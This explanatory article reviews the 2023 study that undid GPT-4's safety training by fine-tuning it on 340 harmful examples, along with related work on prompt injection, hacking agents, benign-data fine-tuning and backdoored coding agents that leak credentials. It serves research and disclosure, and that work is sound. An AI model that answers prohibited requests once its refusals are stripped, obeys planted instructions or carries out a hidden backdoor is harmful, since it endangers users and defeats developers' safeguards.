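# Removing GPT-4's safety training by fine-tuning: the 2023 study from Daniel Kang's lab

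## Background: safety training, the fine-tuning service and Kang's research on misuse

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. OpenAI released it in March 2023, after training it to decline harmful requests such as those for help with weapons or fraud. In November of that year, six researchers, five at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and one at Stanford, reported that OpenAI's own customisation service could undo this training. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) needed 340 training examples to produce a version of GPT-4 that answered 95% of a set of prohibited test requests. Daniel Kang, the last author, leads a group at Illinois that measures how people could misuse commercial AI models, and the study is one of a series.

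### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the sources as public data, including text from the internet, and data licensed from others. It omits almost all other details, including the size of the model and the make-up of the dataset. A pretrained model has learned a good deal of chemistry, law and programming, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

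Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such a model towards answers that people rate highly. OpenAI has published no full recipe for GPT-4, but it did for InstructGPT, an earlier family of models built on GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors. They wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and from these rankings OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights (the billions of numbers that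 determine its behaviour) so as to raise this quantity:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

The prompt is x and the answer is y. The model being trained is π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y. The starting model, which has learned only from the contractors' written answers, is π₀. The reward model's score is r(x, y), and E is the average over prompts and π's answers to them. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If both models give an answer the same probability, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the answer's score falls by 2.3β. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising hard against it produces answers that score well but read badly. OpenAI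 also tried adding a term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.

The formula has no term for harm, so a model learns to refuse harmful requests only if the raters and the company choose to reward refusals. The InstructGPT team told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. For GPT-4, OpenAI added a reward for refusing harmful requests.

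RLHF seems to leave most of the model's knowledge intact. OpenAI compared the pretrained GPT-4 with the RLHF version on multiple-choice exam questions, found that they did equally well on average, and concluded that the model's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining. Exam questions differ greatly from questions about weapons, but the finding suggests that a model that refuses to explain something has probably not lost the information.

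### What the fine-tuning service let a customer do

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of example prompts and responses. In its usual form, supervised fine-tuning, it works just as the imitation step of InstructGPT did. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for a prompt x and a response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on is

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

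where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the response, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on open-source training software, sets out the same loss in slightly different symbols. A token to which the model already gives a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training works hardest on whatever the model would not have written by itself. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, which means that raising some of them lowers the rest. A firm that trains a model on German replies gets a model that seldom opens in English.

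With this loss, the model learns only from the examples. Unlike the RLHF formula, the loss has no reward model to score whether a response is good or harmful, and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In August 2023, OpenAI opened a paid API for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, which let customers train the model on their own examples. The announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, suggested uses such as making the model always answer in a given language, format its output consistently or keep to a brand's tone. Training cost $0.008 per thousand tokens, so three passes through a 100,000-token file cost $2.40. OpenAI promised that fine-tuning for GPT-4 would follow that autumn. In November, it announced an experimental programme for GPT-4, to which developers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would be able to apply (*New models and developer products announced at DevDay*, 2023).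 OpenAI warned that GPT-4 had so far gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 had.

According to Zhan and colleagues, customers of the fine-tuning service could upload pairs of prompts and responses and set the number of epochs, or passes through the data. They could not change any other training setting or inspect the model. OpenAI kept the weights, trained and hosted the model on its own servers, and charged for each use. It also ran the uploaded examples through a moderation filter, an automatic check for harmful content.

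These controls were few, but they affected the main barrier to misuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals. With a closed-weight model like GPT-4, RLHF trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and closed access stopped users from undoing that training. Both were needed, because a closed model without RLHF will answer harmful questions for anyone with an account. The fine-tuning API kept the weights on OpenAI's servers but let customers change them by choosing the training examples. A fine-tuning attack, which is fine-tuning done to remove a model's safety training, requires only that ability.

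### Kang's studies of misuse

Kang's earlier research was on making machine-learning analysis easier for scientists to use. He changed direction because of ChatGPT, which he thought would be "a big deal for nonexperts", according to *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024), a profile published by his university. In the studies that followed, the researchers take commercial models as sold, usually through the API available to any paying customer, and give them a fixed list of harmful tasks. They count the successes and often calculate the dollar cost of each, which can be compared with the price of human labour. Each result is specific to the models on sale at the time.

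Kang's research on misuse considered cost from the start. In February 2023 Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, estimated that a language model could write a personalised scam email for between $0.0064 and $0.016, against roughly $0.10 for a person. They also had five models write 50 emails each, and three people rated how convincing every email was on a scale from one to five. ChatGPT averaged 4.4, while the original GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions, averaged 1.7. The cost estimate for a person is shaky. It takes the lowest call-centre wage in a 2007 survey, adjusts it for inflation and multiplies it by the length of a typical call; a second method gave $0.15 to $0.45. The estimate for the model covers only the cost of generating text once the user has got past OpenAI's safeguards. The researchers also did not test whether the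 emails would deceive real recipients. The paper does establish that the models that were better at following instructions were also much better at writing scams.

In the fine-tuning study of November 2023, unlike in the rest of the series, the researchers altered the model before they tested it. Three months later the group went back to unaltered models and gave them tools. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Each agent had a web browser, a command line and six public documents about web security. The researchers set up 15 test websites, each with one vulnerability and closed off from the internet. They gave each of ten models five ten-minute attempts at every site, without telling the agents what the vulnerability was. GPT-4 broke into 11 of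 the 15 sites at least once (73.3%), and 42.7% of its individual attempts worked. GPT-3.5 broke into one site, and the eight open-weight models broke into none. Without the documents and the detailed instructions, GPT-4 did little better than GPT-3.5, so its success depended partly on how the researchers had built the agent.

Fang and colleagues put the cost at $9.81 per successful attack, against about $80 for a human analyst. They got the first figure by dividing the average cost of a run, $4.19, by the overall success rate. This method favors GPT-4, since it never got into four of the sites and more money might not have helped. The researchers also tested the agent on about 50 real websites, picked because they looked old and neglected, and it found one vulnerability, on a site that held no personal data. The detail most relevant to safety training is a passing remark that OpenAI's API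 did nothing to block the hacking, so there were no refusals to remove.

The next study, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), examined attacks in which the victim is the agent's own user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that somebody else's agent will read, such as a product review or a shared note. In one test case, a user asks for reviews of a doctor, and one of the reviews contains an order to book an appointment. *InjecAgent* paired 17 ordinary user requests with 62 attacker instructions, and tested 30 agents on the resulting 1,054 cases. An agent based on GPT-4 carried out the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the researchers reinforced the planted text. Versions of GPT-4 fine-tuned to use tools were far more resistant, at about 7% in both settings. Fine-tuning can therefore accompany safer behaviour as well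 as its loss, depending on the examples. The tests were simulated, and GPT-4 helped write the tools' replies, so the percentages measure how readily an agent obeys planted text and are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work against live accounts.

Kang's group then moved from websites of its own making to flaws in real software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 publicly known vulnerabilities when it had the published description of each, and 7% when it did not. Finding the flaw was evidently the hard part. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, tried to close the gap by dividing the work: a planning agent explored the site, a manager chose among six specialists, and each specialist tried one type of attack. They tested the team on 14 real vulnerabilities,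 all published after the date at which GPT-4's training data ended, and withheld the descriptions. ("Zero-day" normally means a flaw unknown to whoever runs the system. These flaws were public, and only the agents were in the dark.)

The team of agents exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities within five tries and succeeded in 18% of single tries, over four times the rate of a GPT-4 agent working alone. The 42% is a rough figure because there were only 14 vulnerabilities, so each one changes it by seven percentage points. Two widely used vulnerability scanners found nothing they could exploit. A run cost $4.39 and a successful exploit cost $24.40, compared with an estimated $75 for an expert. Two models whose weights anyone can download exploited none of the vulnerabilities in the same set-up. One of them, Llama 3.1, refused in 31% of cases, more often than GPT-4 did.

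Partly because earlier samples were small, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark, *CVE-Bench*. They collected 40 vulnerabilities in web applications, all with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10 in the standard rating system, and rebuilt each application in an isolated environment. Reproducing each vulnerability took 5 to 24 hours of work. An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight kinds of damage, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator, and a program checks the outcome. Three types of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, exploited up to 13% of the vulnerabilities, at $0.60 to $1.70 per task. The paper is inconsistent about the 13% figure. Its introduction gives 13% as the best result when agents receive a description of the vulnerability, but its results section gives 13% without a description and 25% with one.

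Leading AI companies and governments use the benchmark, according to *Daniel Kang*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Later auditing found faults in the original scoring method, and the benchmark's maintainers corrected them in version 2.0. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), the best reported score on the first version rose from 12.5% in March 2025 to 90% in February 2026, achieved with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

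## The experiment on GPT-4

Zhan and colleagues wanted a version of GPT-4 that would answer prohibited requests and still be as capable as the original. Customers controlled little besides the training examples, so the attack depended almost entirely on them.

### The training and test data

The team began with 598 prompts that violated OpenAI's usage policy. Most came from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests that researchers use to test safety training. Three undergraduate research assistants went through the policy and wrote the others to break each rule. They skipped the rule on child sexual abuse material because breaking it would have been illegal. The prompts vary widely in seriousness because the policy covered payday loans as well as weapons.

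The researchers picked 59 prompts at random and kept them for testing. GPT-4 would usually have refused to answer the other 539, so they got example answers from an uncensored version of Llama 2, a much weaker open-weight model from Meta. One author then sorted the answers into three classes. An answer was "fully harmful" if it did what the prompt asked without trying to put the user off, "partially harmful" if it did what the prompt asked but advised against it, and "not harmful" if it did not answer the prompt. The team discarded the "not harmful" answers, which left 340 pairs of prompts and answers. These totaled 87,743 tokens, or about 258 tokens (under 200 words) per pair.

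### Refusals before and after

GPT-4 answered 4 of the 59 test prompts (6.8%) before fine-tuning and 56 (94.9%) afterwards. The unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same four that the original GPT-4 did: an article promoting gambling, some tax advice, and emails advertising a multi-level marketing scheme and payday loans. Zhan and colleagues concede that all but the tax advice are borderline under OpenAI's rules, so the original GPT-4 refused nearly everything it clearly should have refused.

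With only 59 prompts, both percentages are uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion, runs between the two values of

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives about 3% to 16% before fine-tuning and 86% to 98% after. The two ranges are so far apart that chance cannot account for the difference, although the "95%" in the paper's abstract could easily have come out at 88% with another set of prompts.

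The team then repeated the training with random portions of the data. A tenth of it, about 34 examples, was enough to bring compliance close to 100%. However, the model trained on this smaller set gave more partially harmful answers, so the training removed refusals sooner than it removed warnings.

The researchers also tried 16 harder prompts. The fine-tuned model answered 10 of them directly (63%, with an interval of 39% to 82%) and the other 6 only after further conversation. An earlier version of the paper has two case studies instead, one on modifying a firearm and one on a biological toxin. In both, the fine-tuned model refused a direct question but complied later in the conversation. In the firearm case, the researchers had the same conversation with the original GPT-4, which kept refusing.

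Anyone who can build the training file already has an uncensored model that answers most of the questions in it, so they gain little when GPT-4 answers them too. As Zhan and colleagues point out, an attacker might want GPT-4 for information that the weaker model lacks. The result on these harder prompts, 10 out of 16, is therefore more relevant to judging that danger than 56 out of 59, though it is much less certain.

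### Whether GPT-4 stayed capable

Training on a weaker model's answers might have lowered GPT-4's performance towards that model's level. To check, the team ran both OpenAI models on five standard benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. MMLU and AGIEval contain exam questions, and GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions.

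| Benchmark | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (informativeness only) | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.998 |
| AGIEval | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 | 0.397 |
| MMLU | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| gsm-8k | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| WinoGrande | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 | 0.552 |

GPT-4 lost between 0.7 and 3 percentage points on four of the benchmarks and gained one point on TruthfulQA. The gain means little, because the researchers did not expect the fine-tuned models to be truthful and so scored only whether an answer was informative. A false answer can score as well as a true one on that measure, and a model that has stopped declining questions should do well on it.

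The gsm-8k scores are strangely low. Zhan and colleagues got 37% for GPT-4 and 2% for GPT-3.5, while OpenAI's technical report gives 92.0% and 57.1%. Their MMLU scores of 82.0% and 69.0% are much closer to OpenAI's 86.4% and 70.0%. The models were evidently not at fault, so the low scores probably came from how the team ran the maths test.

The likeliest explanation is that the models had to give the answer straight away. OpenAI had GPT-4 write out its reasoning first, and on grade-school maths this makes an enormous difference. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, measured GPT-4 at 43.8% when it answered directly and 90.9% when it wrote out the steps. For ChatGPT they got 28.1% and 61.5%. A direct answer would account for GPT-4's 0.37, but hardly for GPT-3.5's 0.02. Perhaps the scoring failed to recognise answers in the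 form in which GPT-3.5 gave them. Its WinoGrande score is odd as well, at 0.549 on a test with two options per question, where guessing gets 0.5 and OpenAI reports 81.6%. (OpenAI's figures are not strictly comparable. For these benchmarks it tested GPT-4 before RLHF, and the training data included part of the gsm-8k training set.)

This only partly undermines the claim that GPT-4 remained useful. If the team tested each model in the same way before and after fine-tuning, the comparison is still fair, and it shows no great loss in answering exam questions or doing sums in one step. But a model trained on short answers from a weaker one might become worse at working through a problem, and a test that leaves no room for working cannot detect this. The low scores also exaggerate GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, though the fine-tuned GPT-4 is still about 12 points ahead on MMLU and AGIEval. Later evidence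 from another model is reassuring. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B to refuse biology and maths questions, then fine-tuned the refusals away, and found that it kept most of its original accuracy.

### What the attack cost

Zhan and colleagues put the cost of repeating the whole process at under $245. Writing the prompts is by far the largest item, at $135. A research assistant paid $17 an hour wrote some of the prompts by hand in about an hour, and the team scaled up that cost as if it had paid for the AdvBench prompts too. Having an outside firm sort 539 answers at $0.08 each adds $43. Generating the answers on a rented processor comes to roughly $2 at the paper's rates, if the discarded answers were about as long as the rest. These three items add up to the paper's subtotal of $180.

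The remaining $63.18 is for training GPT-4. OpenAI had not published a price for this, so the researchers multiplied the GPT-3.5 training price of $0.008 per thousand tokens by 30, the ratio between the two models' prices for generating text, to get $0.24 per thousand tokens. At that rate, one pass through 87,743 tokens would cost $21.06, so the paper's figure implies three passes. The final version of the paper gives the GPT-3.5 training price as $0.080, which appears to be a typo. The earlier version gives $0.0080, which is what OpenAI charged, and only that price yields the $2.10 that both versions give for training GPT-3.5.

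The assumed price for GPT-4 turned out to be too high. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* lists training for GPT-4 at $90 per million tokens, or $0.09 per thousand. Three passes would have cost $23.69, and the whole attack about $204. That total includes well over $100 for prompts that anyone could download for free, but it leaves out failed attempts and the time the researchers spent devising the method. It also assumes that the attacker can fine-tune GPT-4, which most customers could not do in November 2023. A private individual could afford any total in this range.

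### How well the design supports the conclusions

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The author who sorted the training answers did not do so blind, the fine-tuned model tended to refuse requests unlike its training data, and the cost of writing good prompts was the hardest to estimate. Other weaknesses also affect how the 95% figure should be interpreted.

One weakness is that the training and test prompts came from the same pool, and AdvBench is full of repetition. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity between its 520 prompts. Over 45% were near-identical to at least one other prompt (a score of 0.95 or more), and over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from gsm-8k. If the team used the whole of AdvBench, about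 51 of the 59 test prompts came from it, and some 23 of those had a near-identical partner somewhere in the pool. The filtering will have removed some of the partners, but in many cases the team must have tested GPT-4 on almost the same question that it had just learned to answer.

The repetition also means that the 59 prompts amount to fewer than 59 independent tests, so the true margin of error is wider than 86% to 98%. Even so, GPT-4 refused nearly all of these requests before fine-tuning and answered nearly all of them afterwards, which shows that the fine-tuning removed refusals for requests of this kind. The evidence on other kinds of requests comes from the 16 harder prompts and the case studies, where the model was more resistant.

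Grading is a common source of error in such studies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) graded one set of attacks on three open-weight models in several ways. The success rate was 96.0% when they searched the answers for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes from one of the models only repeated the request in English. A human reader would notice this, and according to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), automated methods generally overstate success compared with human judges.

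Zhan and colleagues had a member of their own team grade the responses. A colleague generated them, and the grader was not told which model each had come from. But the model must usually have been easy to guess, because the original GPT-4 turned down most prompts with the same short sentence and the fine-tuned model hardly ever refused. A second grader from outside the team would have been better. Still, the success rate would fall below half only if the grader had misjudged at least 27 of the 56 successes, which is hard to believe when the main question is whether the model answered.

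Partially harmful answers counted as successes. This is reasonable for a study of refusals, since an attacker can ignore a warning, and the team applied the same rule to both versions of GPT-4. But the answers counted in the 95% success rate may still include warnings, and the rate does not measure how much of GPT-4's safety training was removed.

A more serious gap is that the researchers did not fine-tune a comparison model on benign data, so they could not tell whether the harmful answers removed the refusals or whether almost any fine-tuning would have weakened them. Pelrine reports in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* that 15 harmful examples or 100 benign ones were enough to remove GPT-4's core safeguards. This independently confirms that customers could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, but it also suggests that harmful content was not essential. If so, the study's 340 examples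 are one way to produce the effect and do little to explain why it happens.

Finally, the team did not test whether the answers would help anyone do harm. The grader judged only whether a response contained useful information. Nikolić and colleagues note that telling good weapons instructions from bad ones takes expertise, and that one would also need a model without safety training for comparison. The success rate therefore measures only how often the model complied. A compliant GPT-4 is plausibly more dangerous than a compliant Llama 2, because its answers can draw on much more information, but the experiment did not measure the difference.

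### Disclosure and reception

The researchers did the work as part of a red-teaming exercise with OpenAI, in which outsiders attack a company's product to find its weaknesses. They reported their results to OpenAI, which then added safeguards. When they ran the attack again, OpenAI's service blocked some harmful prompts, which made the attack harder. Their own training examples still got through, even though the team had chosen all 340 for being harmful and OpenAI had announced in August 2023 that it checked training data with both its ordinary moderation tool and a second system powered by GPT-4.

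Kang's team put together 340 prompts, with answers, as training data. The weapons instructions came later, from the case studies, after the training was over. *New Scientist* covered the study soon after it appeared, and the computing school at Illinois published a short notice of the article, Siebel School's *GPT-4 developer tool can be exploited for misuse with no easy fix* (2023). The notice wrongly states that the team had "discovered 340 prompts" in OpenAI's tool that could give terrorists instructions for weapons.

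Zhan and colleagues published the paper in June 2024 at NAACL, a major computational linguistics conference. The published version adds the experiments with less training data, which test how little the attack needs, and those with the 16 harder prompts, which test how well it carries over to harder requests. In May 2026 OpenAI added a note to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) saying that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform and had closed it to new users, so new customers can no longer try the attack there.

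## Other fine-tuning experiments and why refusals disappear

Three other groups reported fine-tuning attacks in the last three months of 2023. Their work fills two gaps in the GPT-4 study, which tested the model on requests much like its training data and had no comparison model trained on benign data.

### Attacks on other models

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful questions and answers, which took under an hour of processor time. They then asked the models 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, subjects they had kept out of the training data. The original models answered between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, and the fine-tuned ones answered 98% to 99.5%. The larger of two Llama 2 models reached 93% with only 50 examples. Although the training data was all in English,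 this model also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. Its average score on six tests of general ability fell from 55.8 to 55.1.

These results make it unlikely, at least for open-weight models, that a fine-tuning attack only teaches a model to answer questions like those in its training data. The models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned also stopped refusing requests on subjects that the data didn't cover.

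In the same month, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed-weight model. They wrote 330 harmful test instructions that did not appear in the training data, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from one to five, and the researchers reported the share rated five. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%. Using a hundred examples added only three points. Llama 2 was slightly more resistant, reaching 50% with ten examples and about 80% with 50.

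Companies then improved their defences, and *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 these early attacks no longer worked on commercial services, but newer ones did. The team fine-tuned the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered customers for fine-tuning, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, using 100 harmful examples for each. They compared several kinds of attack by scoring the models' answers to 60 harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and quality. The most effective kind of attack brought the models' scores close to 1. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) were much less effective without fine-tuning. The strong ones that the team tried scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

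A training run cost about $50 on average. Three of the four OpenAI models the team checked did about as well on exam questions after training as before, while GPT-4.1 mini got worse. In several cases the newer models were more vulnerable than the older ones. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is direct and convincing but not whether it is correct, which was also the main limitation of the GPT-4 study. All of these models are now well behind the companies' best.

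Results from one model may not hold for another. Li, Liu and colleagues reran a range of published attacks under uniform conditions in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size. Some attacks that edit a model's weights directly had worked on earlier models but were less effective on modern open-weight ones.

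The table sets the main experiments side by side. It includes two by Pelrine and four co-authors, who fine-tuned GPT-4 on benign data.

| Study | Model | Training examples | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models | 100 harmful | Share of 200 questions answered | 0–25.5% | 98–99.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | Share of 330 answers with the top harm score | 1.8% | 88.8% |
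| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 10 harmful | Same | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful | Share of 59 requests answered | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Pelrine | GPT-4 | 100 benign, safety-related | Share of answers with the top harm score, with a prompting aid | 0.8% | 71.2% |
| Pelrine | GPT-4 | 1,000 benign, ordinary | Same | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Murphy and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude 3 Haiku | 100 harmful | Average StrongREJECT score, 0 to 1 | Low | Near 1 for the strongest attack |

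These figures can't be used to rank the attacks or the models, because the studies measured success differently. An answer that complies but adds a warning counts as a success in the GPT-4 study, but might well miss the top harm score that Qi and colleagues required. The gap between 94.9% and 88.8% therefore does not show that GPT-4 was easier to attack than GPT-3.5. A StrongREJECT average is not a success rate, since a model can score 0.5 either by getting half marks on every request or by refusing half the requests and answering the rest perfectly. The only safe comparisons are between the before and after figures in one row, or between rows from the same study.

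### Fine-tuning on benign data

In the two experiments by Pelrine's team, fine-tuning GPT-4 on a thousand ordinary instructions with helpful responses barely changed its rate of harmful answers. Fine-tuning it on a hundred equally benign examples on safety-related subjects raised the rate to 71.2%. Text from books, which the team classed as neutral, raised it to 34.4%.

The team measured all of these rates with a prompting aid, an addition to the test requests that made harmful answers more likely. Without it, the safety-related examples raised the share of answers with the top harm score from 0.0% to 37.3%, and the text from books raised it to 23.3%. About half of the most striking result therefore depends on the aid, but 37.3% is still a large increase.

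Not all fine-tuning removed GPT-4's refusals, so the content of the 340 harmful examples probably mattered. In the experiments with benign data, the subject of the examples mattered far more than their number.

In separate experiments, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public instruction-following datasets. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama 2 7B's rate rose by fewer percentage points, from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories. The researchers suggest that new training may overwrite the old, which is called catastrophic forgetting, or that training a model to be helpful may work against its training to be harmless. Their experiments do not distinguish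 between these explanations.

Later results are mixed as well. Murphy and colleagues found that benign data alone had only a limited effect on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, whatever training settings they used, but Li and colleagues found cases in which purely benign samples compromised a model's safety training. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can't know in advance whether this will weaken its safety training, and so has to test the model again afterwards.

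Kang's lab has since studied benign training in agents. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) took small open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5 family and trained them to look things up before answering. They used reinforcement learning on about 79,000 factual questions, rewarding correct answers but not safety. Another language model judged the models' answers to 313 harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 14.3% of the requests without a search tool, 27.3% with one, and 36.3% after the training. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 31.3%, 52.7% and 63.5%.

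Zhan and colleagues conclude that training search agents only for usefulness makes them less safe, but this holds for only one of their two training algorithms. The figures above come from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With GRPO, the other algorithm, the larger model's rate fell to 20.0%, below that of the untrained agent. Lost refusals may also be only part of the cause. The PPO-trained agent searched more often, and more of its searches were unsafe, so it had more harmful material to draw on. When Zhan and colleagues added rewards for safe searches and safe, helpful answers to the PPO training, the larger model's rate dropped to 0.2% and it answered factual questions as accurately as before.

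If benign training can weaken refusals, it might also weaken harmful behaviour that somebody has planted. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open-weight coding models in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They gave each model a backdoor, which made it issue a command to send secret credentials to an attacker only when the input contained a particular pattern. The backdoor worked in all 100 test cases at first. After benign fine-tuning on coding tasks, it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of cases for the three models. Reinforcement learning on further coding tasks left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

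An attacker who prepares the model with this later training in mind can make the backdoor survive it much more often. The researchers refined the backdoor before handing over the model, and in the 7-billion-weight model it then worked in 74% of cases after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. They rightly present this as a danger for companies that build agents on other people's models. But a developer who ran a standard software benchmark on the largest model would have seen that something was wrong, because it solved 33.7% of the tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 6.7% afterwards.

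### Why so little training is enough

Yang and colleagues counted about 100,000 examples in Meta's safety training for Llama 2, and fine-tuning on 100 examples undid most of its effect. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why so few examples were enough.

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes very little. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) used artificial tasks generated by fixed rules to study how fine-tuning affects abilities that a model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities themselves. It usually added a thin layer of control over them, which the researchers call a wrapper, and this made an ability seem to have disappeared. When they trained the model further on a task for which the ability was useful, the ability returned within a few updates.

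If safety training is also a wrapper, a fine-tuning attack only needs to remove it and doesn't need to teach the model any chemistry or programming. This fits the finding that attacked models keep most of their performance on general tests. Jain and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task could remove the safety wrapper by accident. That happened to some extent with GPT-3.5, but hardly at all when GPT-4 was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. The wrapper account explains why refusals can disappear quickly, but it is less useful for predicting which data will remove them.

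Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) propose more specifically, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 and Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, opened over 96% of their replies to harmful requests with one of a few stock phrases. Versions without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama 2) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests. When the researchers started these versions' replies with the most effective refusal phrase, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, because a reply that opens like a refusal naturally continues as one, even without safety training.

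Conversely, when the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models went from almost never continuing it to continuing it more than half the time.

The fine-tuning loss shows why an attack would hit this weak point first. Take an invented training example in which the response complies with a prohibited request. The safety-trained model nearly always opens with a refusal, so it gives the response's first token a probability of only 0.02. Once the answer is under way the rest is fairly predictable, and a typical later token gets 0.6. Their contributions to the loss are

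−log 0.02 ≈ 3.9 and −log 0.6 ≈ 0.5.

The loss on the opening token is almost eight times the loss on a later one. In a 100-token response, the other 99 tokens still have a larger total loss, about 51. But those tokens differ from one example to the next and move the weights in many directions, while every example shifts the opening away from refusal. Training therefore changes the opening first.

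Training that changes only how the model opens its responses can greatly increase the share of requests it answers. Suppose that once the model begins to comply, it finishes the answer 90% of the time. If it has a 2% chance of opening with compliance, it answers 1.8% of requests. If training raises that chance to 60% and changes nothing after the opening, it answers 54%.

Qi and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples and measured the loss at each position in the response. The loss was highest for the first few tokens, and the model's probabilities changed most there. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The attack was weaker when they used a form of fine-tuning that restricts how much the probabilities of the opening tokens can change. That result is better evidence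 than the timing alone, because it shows that the attack partly depends on changing the opening.

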